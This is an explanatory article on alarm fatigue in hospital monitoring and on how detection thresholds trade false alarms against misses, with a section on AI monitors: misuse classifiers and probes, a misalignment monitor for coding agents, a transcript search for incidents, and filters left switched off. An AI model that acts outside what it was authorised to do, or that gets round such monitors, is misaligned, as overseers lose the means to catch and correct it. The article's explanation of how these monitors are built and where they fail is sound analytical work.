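# Alarm fatigue and detection thresholds set to limit false positives

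## What alarm fatigue is and how a detector's errors are counted

A bedside monitor in an intensive care unit tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and it sounds an alarm when a reading goes outside its limits. Most of these alarms require no action. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital for a month and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*). People who work among so many alarms tend to respond more slowly or less carefully, and they stop responding to some of them. This is called alarm fatigue. It has been a recognised safety problem in US hospitals since at least 2013, when The Joint Commission published *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*, but it can arise wherever people have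 to respond to a detector whose alarms seldom require action.

The usual remedy for alarm fatigue is to make the detector harder to set off. This reduces the number of alarms, but some patients in real trouble then set off none. Whether staff ignore an alarm or the alarm never sounds, nobody acts on an event that the equipment could have caught.

### One alarm, from the electrode to the nurse

One patient in the San Francisco study had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. Electrodes on the skin measured the heart's electrical activity, and the monitor's software converted this measurement into a heart rate. The heart rate served as the score, a number that rises as a case looks more like the event the alarm is for. (Where a low reading is the danger, as with blood oxygen, the score is how far the reading has fallen.) The software then compared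 the score with a threshold, the score at or above which a detector raises an alarm. The hospital's default threshold for a high heart rate was 130 beats per minute. This patient's rate averaged 130 to 135, so the alarm went off.

Once an alarm sounds, someone has to notice it, decide whether to go and look, and treat the patient if necessary. For this patient, the high-heart-rate alarm went off 15,433 times and a separate fibrillation alarm 15,296 times, a total of about 211 alarms an hour over a six-day stay. Nobody changed the settings, though Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the heart-rate limit to 150 and turned the fibrillation alarm into a silent text message.

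*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terms used in IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarm systems. A reading that violates an alarm limit creates an alarm condition, and the monitor conveys the condition to staff with an alarm signal. The limit may be a number or an algorithm's rule, such as six abnormal beats in a row at a rate of 100 or more. A reading may violate a limit and still lie in the normal physiological range, so a violation does not prove that anything is wrong.

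Even a nurse who trusts every alarm can answer only so many. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* points out that one nurse often looks after several monitored patients and has to choose between them when their alarms coincide. Review capacity is the number of alarms that the available people can examine properly in a given time.

### What the term covers

Researchers have not settled on a definition of alarm fatigue. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many described it only loosely or not at all. The publications used 27 methods to measure it, most of them questionnaires. The reviewers' working definition includes sensory overload, emotional strain and a gradual loss of responsiveness, all resulting from repeated exposure to frequent or nonactionable alarms.

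That definition covers both a feeling and a behaviour. A nurse may find the noise exhausting and still answer every alarm. Whether anyone catches the event depends on the behaviour, so it is more useful here to define alarm fatigue by the behaviour alone, as a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. Klopfenstein and colleagues quote similar wording from the standard, which describes a "delayed, inadequate, inappropriate, or absent" response.

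When most alarms turn out to be false, staff lose confidence in the system and disregard it even when it is right, which Michels and colleagues call the "crying wolf" effect. They write that too many true alarms can also cause fatigue. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* treats conditioned inattention as the most dangerous form of alarm fatigue, in which staff who have heard thousands of alarms that needed no action assume without thinking that the next one is not life-threatening either.

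According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers generally accept that more alarms mean more fatigue, but evidence for the exact correlation and its size is lacking.

### False alarms and alarms that need no action

A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm raised when the event it is meant to detect is absent. For example, a patient brushing his teeth can shake the electrodes and produce a signal that looks like a lethal rhythm on the screen. A nonactionable alarm is one that calls for no intervention, which includes both false alarms and unimportant true ones.

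Alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a run of beats from the heart's lower chambers at a moderate rate, show the difference between a false alarm and a nonactionable one. The San Francisco data contained 4,361 of these alarms. Nurse scientists who examined the recordings judged 4,135 false and 224 true, and could not decide on two. Treatment guidelines do not call for drugs against this rhythm in hospital, so all 4,361 alarms were nonactionable, including the 224 true ones.

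A true alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, may not call for treatment. Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, which left 168 true alarms. Only 12 of these lasted the 30 seconds at which the guideline recommends treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Better electrodes and software can remove false alarms, but they can't prevent correct alarms for harmless rhythms. Preventing those requires changing which rhythms set off an alarm. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* also states that too many false alarms make staff apathetic, while insignificant alarms distract them and may lead them to disable the system.

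Writers often confuse the false positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026), a simulation of alarm filtering for patients monitored at home, gives "false positive alert rates of 74-99%" in its summary, but its introduction gives the same range as the share of alarms that are nonactionable. A reader who takes the summary's figure as a false positive rate will think the sensors are far worse than they are.

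Actionability is also hard to measure. Under the standard, an alarm is actionable if one would expect an intervention within a certain time. Klopfenstein and colleagues had more than 13 million alarms, too many to judge by hand, so they used a rule that a computer can apply to hospital records. Under their rule, an alarm is actionable if staff did intervene within the time window. This is a reasonable substitute, but if a patient was deteriorating and nobody came, the alarm counts as nonactionable. The count of nonactionable alarms can therefore include some of the failures that alarm fatigue causes.

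### The four outcomes and the rates

Setting importance aside, a detector has four possible outcomes in each case. If the event is present, an alarm counts as a hit, whether or not anyone answers it, and no alarm counts as a miss, or false negative. If the event is absent, an alarm counts as a false alarm, and no alarm counts as a correct silence.

Suppose that a detector examines 10,000 cases, and that the event is really present in 100 of them.

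| | Event present | Event absent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 90 hits | 990 false alarms | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 misses | 8,910 correct silences | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of real events that the detector flags: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags: 990 / 9,900 = 10%.
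- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are correct: 90 / 1,080, or one in twelve.
- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event is really present: 100 / 10,000 = 1%.

A threshold's operating point is the recall and false-positive rate it produces. Medical papers often report specificity instead of the false-positive rate. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the detector does not flag, here 90%. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers deliberately set their alarms to a low specificity, presumably because a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm.

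The person who answers the alarms notices the detector's precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. Precision can be low because real events are rare, even when a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 10% of harmless cases. If 100 of 10,000 cases are real, eleven of every twelve alarms from this detector are false. If only 10 are real, it produces 9 hits and 999 false alarms, so one alarm in 112 is correct.

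Some authors use "false positive rate" for a different quantity. Drew and colleagues report a false positive rate of 88.8% for the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, but they divided the false alarms by all alarms, so their figure is one minus precision. The same calculation gives 92% for the table above, where the false-positive rate is 10%. Their annotators examined only alarms, so the data do not include events that set off no alarm and cannot be used to calculate the monitors' recall.

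### Two ways to lose an event

An event is detectable if it leaves enough of a trace in the measurements for some workable threshold to catch it. A hospital can fail to respond to such an event in time either because the alarm never fired (a miss) or because the alarm fired but nobody read it or acted on it soon enough (an unheeded alarm).

The table counts only misses. Suppose now that staff respond in time to 60 of the 90 correct alarms. Then 10 events go by without an alarm, 30 go by with one, and the hospital catches 60 of 100. The detector's recall is still 90%. In general,

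share of events caught = recall × share of correct alarms that people heed,

which here is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. A specification sheet for the monitor can give the first factor at best. The second belongs to the ward.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of alarms. People then have time to examine more of those that remain and less reason to distrust them, so they leave fewer correct alarms unanswered. But the detector now misses every real event whose score lies between the old threshold and the new one.

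The two losses also leave different evidence. Drew and colleagues describe a monitored patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on duty recalled hearing. Federal investigators could name alarm fatigue as a contributing cause because the alarms had sounded. When a detector misses an event, there is no alarm to look up, so someone has to learn of the event another way.

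### Detectors that watch AI systems

Developers of AI models run detectors with the same structure. A misuse classifier is a model that scores prompts, answers or conversations for harmful use, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind developed for its language model Gemini. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt, and turns it into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can trigger a countermeasure instead of continuing with the answer. Misuse classifiers also make the same kinds of errors as other detectors, because attackers' requests closely resemble the everyday requests of people who defend computer networks.

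Often no person reviews a detector's alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026)* reports refusal rates for Anthropic's classifiers on live traffic. When an alarm automatically triggers a refusal, a false alarm doesn't tire a reviewer, but a user with a harmless question is refused an answer. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the refusal rate is also close to the false-positive rate, much as the detector in the table flags 10.8% of all cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

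A misalignment monitor scores an AI agent's actions or reasoning for conduct its developers or users did not authorise. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as writing and running code. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents grades conversations by severity, and this grade serves as the score. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts in five months and tens of millions of agent sessions. The alerts went to human reviewers, and many came from the company's own deliberate tests. That is about seven alerts a day for the whole company, compared with 187 a day for a single hospital bed.

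Such monitors can look for extremely rare events. After Anthropic found four cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it searched about 481 million transcripts for more. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, far more than any staff could read, so the company had its model Claude review them. The review led back to the four known incidents. Most of the flags were nonactionable but not necessarily false, since a transcript flagged for a web address may well have contained one.

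Alarms can also go unheeded for reasons other than fatigue. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use turned off logging and the blocking of dangerous exchanges on the platforms where contractors rated Anthropic's models. Flagged traffic did not reach a reviewer until April 2026.

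## Alarm fatigue in hospitals and the Joint Commission's 2013 alert

The Joint Commission is an independent non-profit organisation that evaluates and accredits health care providers in the United States. In 2013, it covered more than 20,000 organisations and programmes (The Joint Commission, 2013). It also collects reports of sentinel events, which are serious adverse events such as an unexpected death or a permanent injury. It occasionally publishes a Sentinel Event Alert, a short bulletin on one kind of event, its usual causes and ways to prevent it. Accredited hospitals should consider an alert's suggestions but may adopt reasonable alternatives.

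The Joint Commission published *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*, issue 50 of its alert series, on 8 April 2013. Later papers repeat its claims that 85 to 99% of alarm signals need no intervention and that alarm fatigue is the most common contributor to alarm-related harm. Researchers have since measured the share of signals that need no intervention fairly carefully, but the claim about harm is still hard to check.

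### The 98 reported events

The Joint Commission had reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function, and five in extra care or a longer stay. Ninety-four happened in hospitals, mostly in telemetry units (where staff follow patients' heart rhythms from a distance), intensive care, general medicine and emergency departments.

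The Joint Commission used a case from the *Boston Globe* as an example. In the summer of 2010, a 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury from a falling tree branch. Alarms went off as his heart rate climbed and his blood oxygen fell, but staff came only after an hour, when a critical alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. By then he had irreversible brain damage, and he died several days later. The monitor had detected the problem in time, so this was a case of unheeded alarms rather than a missed detection.

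The alert gives counts for four contributing factors:

- Someone had inappropriately turned alarm signals off (36 events).
- The alarm system was absent or inadequate (30).
- Staff could not hear the signals in all areas (25).
- The alarm settings were improper (21).

The counts add up to more than 98 because one event can have several causes. Most of the counts are for alarms that did not sound or that nobody could hear, rather than alarms that weary staff ignored. Fatigue may still have contributed to some of these events. According to the Joint Commission, clinicians who work amid constant noise may turn alarms down, turn them off or move the limits outside the safe range. A patient who then deteriorates may set off no alarm, so alarm fatigue can lead to missed detections as well as ignored alarms.

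Alarm fatigue appears in a separate list of factors, next to inadequate staffing, poor training and equipment failures. The Joint Commission called it "the most common contributing factor" but gave no count, so readers cannot compare it with the four factors above. The Joint Commission adds in a footnote that most reports are voluntary and represent only a small proportion of actual events, and that they should not be used to infer how often such events happen or whether they are increasing. A ranking of causes based on the same reports would have the same weakness, since hospitals choose what to report and how to explain it.

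The Joint Commission also cited a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database that listed 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010. Industry experts considered that an undercount too. The press release describes this period as four years, but the dates in the alert span five and a half. The periods covered by the two databases overlap by 18 months, and both may include some of the same deaths, so their totals cannot reliably be added.

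### From advice to a requirement

The alert contains eleven recommendations. Five of them match advice from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) and from ECRI Institute, a non-profit organisation that had ranked alarms first or second in its yearly list of health technology hazards since 2007. These five ask hospitals to:

- set up a process for managing and answering alarms in high-risk areas;
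- list the devices that have alarms, with their default settings and the limits that suit each unit;
- write guidelines for alarm settings, and identify situations in which an alarm signal is not clinically necessary;
- write guidelines for fitting the limits to individual patients;
- inspect and maintain the equipment.

The other six cover staff training, regular replacement of single-use sensors, whether critical alarms are audible, priorities for buying alarm technology, a team from several professions, and sharing information about incidents.

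None of the alert's eleven recommendations gives a numerical limit or a target number of alarms. The guidelines for individual patients should state when staff may change the limits to minimise alarms, and by how much, but each hospital has to work out how far it can safely go. The advice to review trends in alarm-related events comes closest to a check on misses, but it will reveal a miss only if someone recognises that an alarm should have sounded and did not.

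When the alert came out, the Joint Commission was already reviewing public comments on a proposed National Patient Safety Goal, a requirement for accredited organisations. It adopted the goal for 2014 as NPSG.06.01.01. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* describes it as a mandate to make clinical alarm systems safer. According to The Hospitalist (2015), the goal had two phases. From January 2014, each hospital had to identify the alarms that were most important to manage in its own circumstances. From January 2016, it also had to have policies on clinically appropriate alarm settings, when staff may change them and who has the authority to change them.

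Nurses at the San Francisco hospital could change a patient's alarm limits themselves, but nurses at the children's hospital where the paediatrician Christopher Bonafide and his colleagues studied alarms needed a physician's order.

### Where the figure of 85 to 99% comes from

The Joint Commission estimated that 85 to 99% of alarm signals "do not require clinical intervention". It attributed these alarms to overly tight limits, unadjusted default settings, dried-out electrodes and misplaced sensors. The alert cites a spring 2011 article in *Horizons*, an AAMI publication, for the estimate, but does not describe the hospitals, the number of alarms or the method behind it.

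The estimate is for nonactionable alarms, but some later papers apply similar figures to false alarms alone. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives 86 to 99.5% for false alarms, and *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* gives 72 to 99% for "false-positive alarms". *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care Among Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Nurses* (Likos and Tanrıkulu, 2026) is closer to the original, giving 85 to 99% for alarms that are false or clinically insignificant.

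*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) cites two studies of children's intensive care, by Lawless in 1994 and by Tsien and Fackler in 1997, in which more than 90% of alarms were not relevant to the patient's safety. It also cites studies of adult intensive care from 1999 and 2009, in which the figure was over 70%. The lower end of the alert's range may therefore be too high for some adult units.

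Bonafide and colleagues then used video to measure the share. They mounted up to six cameras in each patient's room to record the monitor, the patient, and the doors and windows through which staff could look in. Research assistants judged each alarm, and a physician reviewed all their judgements. An alarm counted as actionable if it was correct and led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or if it should have led to one of these but staff missed or misread it. An alarm for an emergency that staff ignored therefore counted as actionable, which it would not have under Klopfenstein and colleagues' rule.

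The recordings contained 2,445 alarms for clinical conditions rather than equipment faults. In intensive care, 87.1% of these alarms were nonactionable, and on the general ward, 99.0% were, close to the two ends of the Joint Commission's range. But the researchers had looked first for nurses whose patients set off many alarms, so the percentages do not describe an average patient.

Their results by type of alarm show that correct alarms often needed no action. On the ward, 87.2% of the 266 heart-rate alarms were correct, but none needed action. Only 24.4% of the ward's low-oxygen alarms were correct, and 1.9% needed action, compared with 38.6% of low-oxygen alarms in intensive care. All five alarms for critical heart rhythms across the two units were false.

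Drew and colleagues found that 88.8% of the alarms they checked in San Francisco, which covered six kinds of heart-rhythm alarm, were false. This is a different measure from the 87.1% reported from children's intensive care, and the two figures are similar only by coincidence. One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. This patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in several of the electrode readings, and the software often failed to count the beats. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the alarms from the other 249 patients were false as well.

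The San Francisco alarms were more reliable for some heart rhythms than for others. False alarms made up 32.3% of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood, and 96.7% of those for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm from the lower chambers. An average across all alarms obscures this difference, and a nurse who knows the equipment may well respond to the two alarms differently.

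### How many alarms staff are exposed to

The Joint Commission wrote that alarm signals can reach several hundred per patient per day, depending on the unit. Drew and colleagues counted 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, with patients occupying an average of 65.9 of the 77 beds. The monitors generated more than 2.5 million alarms in the month, or about 1,250 per occupied bed per day, when silent text messages on the screen are included. Drew and colleagues included these messages because nurses notice them and have to decide whether something is wrong.

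Drew and colleagues compared their count with that from another intensive care database, which had 48 alarms per bed per day. That database covered only patients with a pressure line in an artery, who are usually sedated and move less, so they disturb their electrodes less often. The number of alarms thus depends on the patients and on what the researchers count, as well as on the settings.

More recently, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in central server data from three Swedish emergency departments for October and November 2023. About 86% were technical, mostly from sensors that had lost their signal, and 56,050 concerned vital signs. An alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average at the two larger hospitals, or 17 to 18 an hour for each nurse, and every 120 seconds at the rural hospital. The median monitor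 at each hospital produced only 11 to 15 vital-sign alarms a day, but staff in these open-plan departments also heard the alarms of their colleagues' patients.

### Do nurses respond more slowly after many alarms?

Alarm counts measure how much staff are exposed to alarms. To detect alarm fatigue, researchers also have to measure how staff respond, and Drew and colleagues did not record response times. MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues (2017) write in *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* that proving alarm fatigue exists in hospitals is a complex challenge.

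Bonafide and colleagues' 2015 study was an early attempt to compare nurses' response times with the number of recent nonactionable alarms. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. The comparison covered 647 alarms that were potentially critical and sounded when no clinician was in the room. For each one, they measured the time from the alarm until the nurse entered or looked in through a door or window, and counted the same patient's nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

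| Unit and nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within (min) | 90% answered within (min) | Modelled response time (min) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.5 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 | 7.7 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 | 11.5 |
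| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 | 15.6 |

The modelled times come from a regression that fits a curve to all the response times in a unit. They rise with exposure in both units. The increase from the lowest group to either of the others is statistically significant, but the increase from the middle group to the highest is not. On the ward, the increase came from the slowest responses. The time by which nurses had answered 90% of alarms rose from 25 minutes to more than an hour, but they answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes when exposure was highest, sooner than in the other two groups.

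Bonafide and colleagues knew of only one earlier hospital study that related alarm exposure to response time. In it, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013) found that nurses responded significantly more slowly to low-oxygen alarms from the quarter of adult orthopaedic patients who had the most alarms.

The 2015 study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. Bonafide's group therefore ran a larger one, which *JAMA Pediatrics* published in 2017. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), they filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit between July 2014 and November 2015. The monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. After adjustment, the median response time was 10.4 minutes, and it differed with the circumstances:

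| Circumstance | Response time (min) | Comparison | Response time (min) |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse had one patient | 3.5 | Nurse had several | 10.6 |
| Nurse had under a year's experience | 4.4 | A year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient under the complex care service | 5.3 | Other patients | 11.1 |
| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 | No such alarm | 10.7 |
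| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |

The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had predicted slower responses in the 2015 study, but it had no effect in the larger study. This is the best evidence against the simplest account of alarm fatigue, in which a nurse becomes less responsive over an afternoon of useless alarms. The number of patients per nurse did affect response times, and the 2015 study had not adjusted for it, so workload could explain at least part of the earlier result.

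The 2017 study does not rule out a slower kind of fatigue that builds up over months or years, since a two-hour count could not detect it. Nurses with a year or more of experience took twice as long to respond as newer ones. HealthDay reported that nurses responded more slowly at the end of the workday or when they suffered from "chronic alarm fatigue". But experienced nurses may also be slower because they are better at telling which alarms can wait. On this unit, more than 99% of alarms needed no action.

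Bonafide and his colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, suggesting that nurses use rules of thumb to estimate how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. The table fits this well. Nurses responded faster to alarms for lethal rhythms and to children who had already needed help, and more slowly when a parent was present. The effect of parents may be local, because Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, found the opposite in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit with private rooms.

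In the Swedish data, more alarms also went with slower responses, especially to less severe alarms. Johansson and colleagues found that staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe vital-sign alarm on the monitor and 132 seconds to confirm a less severe one. The response to a severe alarm was one second longer for every additional 128 alarms an hour, and the response to a less severe alarm was one second longer for every additional 4.8. Technical alarms rose from about 100 an hour at five in the morning to 350 in the afternoon. If the relation is linear, an increase of that size would add about two seconds to the response to a severe alarm and 52 seconds to the response to a less severe one.

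These response times are limited evidence of fatigue. Less severe alarms stop on their own when the reading returns to normal, so staff have little reason to hurry to confirm them. Busy hours also bring more patients and more work along with more alarms. Johansson and colleagues could not separate true alarms from false ones, and they did not measure how many alarms each nurse was exposed to. Of the 20 staff they interviewed, some thought that frequent alarms delayed the response to vital-sign alarms, while others believed that colleagues still reacted quickly to the severe ones.

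### What video can rule out

Unlike a questionnaire or an alarm log, video let the researchers see that no clinician was in the room when the alarm sounded and judge for themselves whether it had needed action. They also did not have to rely on a nurse's memory of how fast she came. The nurses knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 in the 2015 study said that they had responded faster because of them, so the recorded delays are, if anything, too short.

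A camera in the patient's room cannot show what the nurse is doing elsewhere. Ward nurses in the 2015 study typically had two to four patients, but the researchers nearly always filmed one at a time and counted only that patient's alarms. A nurse whose filmed patient was quiet could have been hearing many alarms from another patient. She could also have come late because another child needed her more.

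Slow responses may also cause high alarm counts. A loose sensor can keep setting off alarms until someone reattaches it. If a nurse is busy elsewhere for an hour, the patient may accumulate dozens of nonactionable alarms, and the nurse will also be slow to respond to the next potentially critical one. The researchers would then record many alarms followed by a slow response, although the nurse's absence had caused both.

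A long response time also does not always mean that the nurse failed to notice or consider the alarm. Healio (2019) reported on a study in which researchers followed nine nurses at a large children's hospital for 61.3 hours and documented 207 responses to alarms. In 45 cases the nurse was outside the room. She went in to check in a third of these, and otherwise said that the alarm did not warrant it. On video, a nurse who decides not to go in and visits half an hour later on her rounds looks the same as one who never noticed the alarm. Only the nurse who never noticed has alarm fatigue in the sense of a reduced response to the alarm itself. A nurse who chooses to wait may be using her time well, though she will sometimes be wrong.

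In laboratory experiments cited by Bonafide and colleagues, people quickly learn to ignore alarms or answer them more slowly when most are false, so a similar effect in hospitals is plausible. To measure it, researchers would have to compare nurses with the same workload and equally ill patients but different past exposure to alarms. The 2017 study came closest to this and found no effect over a two-hour period.

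### How much harm alarm fatigue causes

Some patients have died after staff failed to respond to alarms, including the man in the *Globe*'s report and the patient whose low-heart-rate alarms nobody recalled hearing. Such cases show that an unanswered alarm can be fatal, but they are weaker evidence of why staff did not respond, because investigators infer fatigue afterwards from noise on the unit and what people remember.

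The video studies suggest the opposite. According to HealthDay, the delays in the 2017 study endangered none of the 100 children, and Bonafide said that the nurses were "doing a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important". But 100 patients are too few to rule out rare harm. If delays harmed 3% of such patients, about one in twenty samples of 100 would include no harmed patients. If they harmed one in a thousand, which would matter a great deal across a country's hospitals, a study of this size would very probably find no harm.

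Surveys can reach more nurses, but their measurements are less direct. Likos and Tanrıkulu used questionnaires to compare alarm fatigue with missed nursing care in the neonatal and paediatric intensive care units of two Turkish hospitals. Nurses reported their own fatigue and missed care at a single point in time. An association between the two could arise because fatigue leads to missed care, because short staffing leads to both, or because nurses who are unhappy with their work answer every question more negatively.

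The number of deaths from alarm fatigue is unknown. The 80 deaths in the Joint Commission's database understate alarm-related deaths, since hospitals report only a small proportion of events. The figure could be too high or too low as a count of deaths from fatigue, because it also includes patients whose alarms were switched off, inaudible or missing. The alert does not give the number of patients whose alarms sounded and went unanswered.

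## How a threshold trades false alarms against misses

When a hospital widens its alarm limits, the events it now misses are harder to count than the alarms it has eliminated. It can estimate the missed events with signal detection theory if it knows how the detector's scores are distributed for real events and for harmless cases. Engineers developed the theory in the 1950s for signals in noisy communication channels, and psychologists then used it to study the senses. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* names Green and Swets's 1966 book as the classic text.

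### Two overlapping distributions

In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) explain the theory with an invented example about glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye. Normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. If a doctor sets the threshold at 30, some diseased eyes fall below it and some normal eyes above it.

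The standard theory assumes that both sets of scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same standard deviation. The overlap depends on one number, d′ ("d prime"), which is the distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the score can't distinguish the two groups. One can also calculate d′ from the recall and false-positive rate at a given threshold, by converting both to standard deviations and subtracting the second from the first. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56.

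Suppose now that a misuse classifier scores one million transcripts a day and that 100 of them are harmful. Harmless transcripts have a mean score of 0, harmful ones have a mean score of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 3. The company can set the threshold wherever it likes:

| Threshold | False alarms a day | Hits | Misses | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 84 | 16 | 0.37% (1 in 271) |
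| 3 | 1,350 | 50 | 50 | 3.6% (1 in 28) |
| 3.3 | 483 | 38 | 62 | 7.3% (1 in 14) |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 84 | 33% (1 in 3) |

A reviewer would much prefer a threshold of 4, at which a third of the alarms are correct, but the detector then misses 84 of the 100 harmful transcripts.

Each further increase in the threshold removes fewer false alarms for every hit lost. Raising it from 2 to 3 removes about 630 false alarms per lost hit, raising it from 3 to 3.3 removes about 73, and raising it from 3.3 to 4 removes only about 20.

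### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. A very strict threshold lies at the bottom left, where the detector flags almost nothing, and a very lenient one lies at the top right, where it flags almost everything. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve. Raising recall without more false alarms requires a better detector, which has a different curve.

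Detectors of nearly equal quality can have very different hit and false-alarm rates, so comparing the rates by eye can mislead. Swets and colleagues give two possible operating points for reading mammograms. With a strict threshold, the radiologist finds 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women. With a lenient one, the radiologist finds 95% and wrongly flags 50%. Under the normal model, d′ is 1.68 for the strict threshold and 1.64 for the lenient one, so the radiologist's skill is practically the same at both.

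In one study, six general radiologists became better at telling malignant abnormalities from benign ones. They first judged 118 mammograms unaided, then read the same cases months later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the share of cancers they correctly identified rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept that share at 67% and cut the false-positive rate from 20% to 8%. For 1,000 referred patients, of whom 320 have cancer, this means either 42 more cancers found or 82 fewer false alarms. Practice may account for a little of the gain, since all six did the unaided reading first.

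In the transcript example, suppose engineers raise d′ from 3 to 4. At a threshold of 3, the new detector catches 84 harmful transcripts with 1,350 false alarms. The old detector produced 22,750 false alarms when set to catch as many.

Sometimes a different score computed from the same data gives fewer misses at the same false alarm rate. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) compared two tests of whether five measurements came from a population with a larger spread than expected, when the population's mean was known. Both tests had a 1% chance of a false alarm. When the true standard deviation was twice the expected one, the test based on the usual sample variance missed the difference 49% of the time, while the test that measured spread around the known mean missed it 42% of the time.

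Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen real event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The transcript classifier's area is high, at 0.983, but the area covers false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and a rate of only 0.1% already means 1,000 false alarms a day. The company can use only the far left edge of the curve, which adds almost nothing to the area, so two detectors with the same area can perform very differently there.

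### The threshold with the lowest cost

To choose a point on the curve, one has to compare the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a miss. Let the cost of either error be how much worse it is than the correct decision on the same transcript. If a transcript with a certain score has a probability h of being harmful, the expected cost of flagging it is (1 − h) × the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of letting it pass is h × the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

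h / (1 − h) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds h / (1 − h) equal the odds before anyone has seen the score, here 100 to 999,900, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the score is for a harmful transcript than for a harmless one. Substituting this gives the rule: flag when

likelihood ratio > (harmless share / harmful share) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

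Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954). The National Academies derive it with calculus, by finding the threshold at which the total burden of errors stops falling. On the ROC curve, this is the point where the slope equals the right-hand side of the rule.

In the example, the likelihood ratio for a score x is e^(3x − 4.5). It rises with the score, so the rule amounts to a threshold. If a miss is 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm, the ratio has to exceed 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10, and the threshold is

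1.5 + ln(9,999) / 3 − ln(1,000) / 3 = 1.5 + 3.07 − 2.30 = 2.27.

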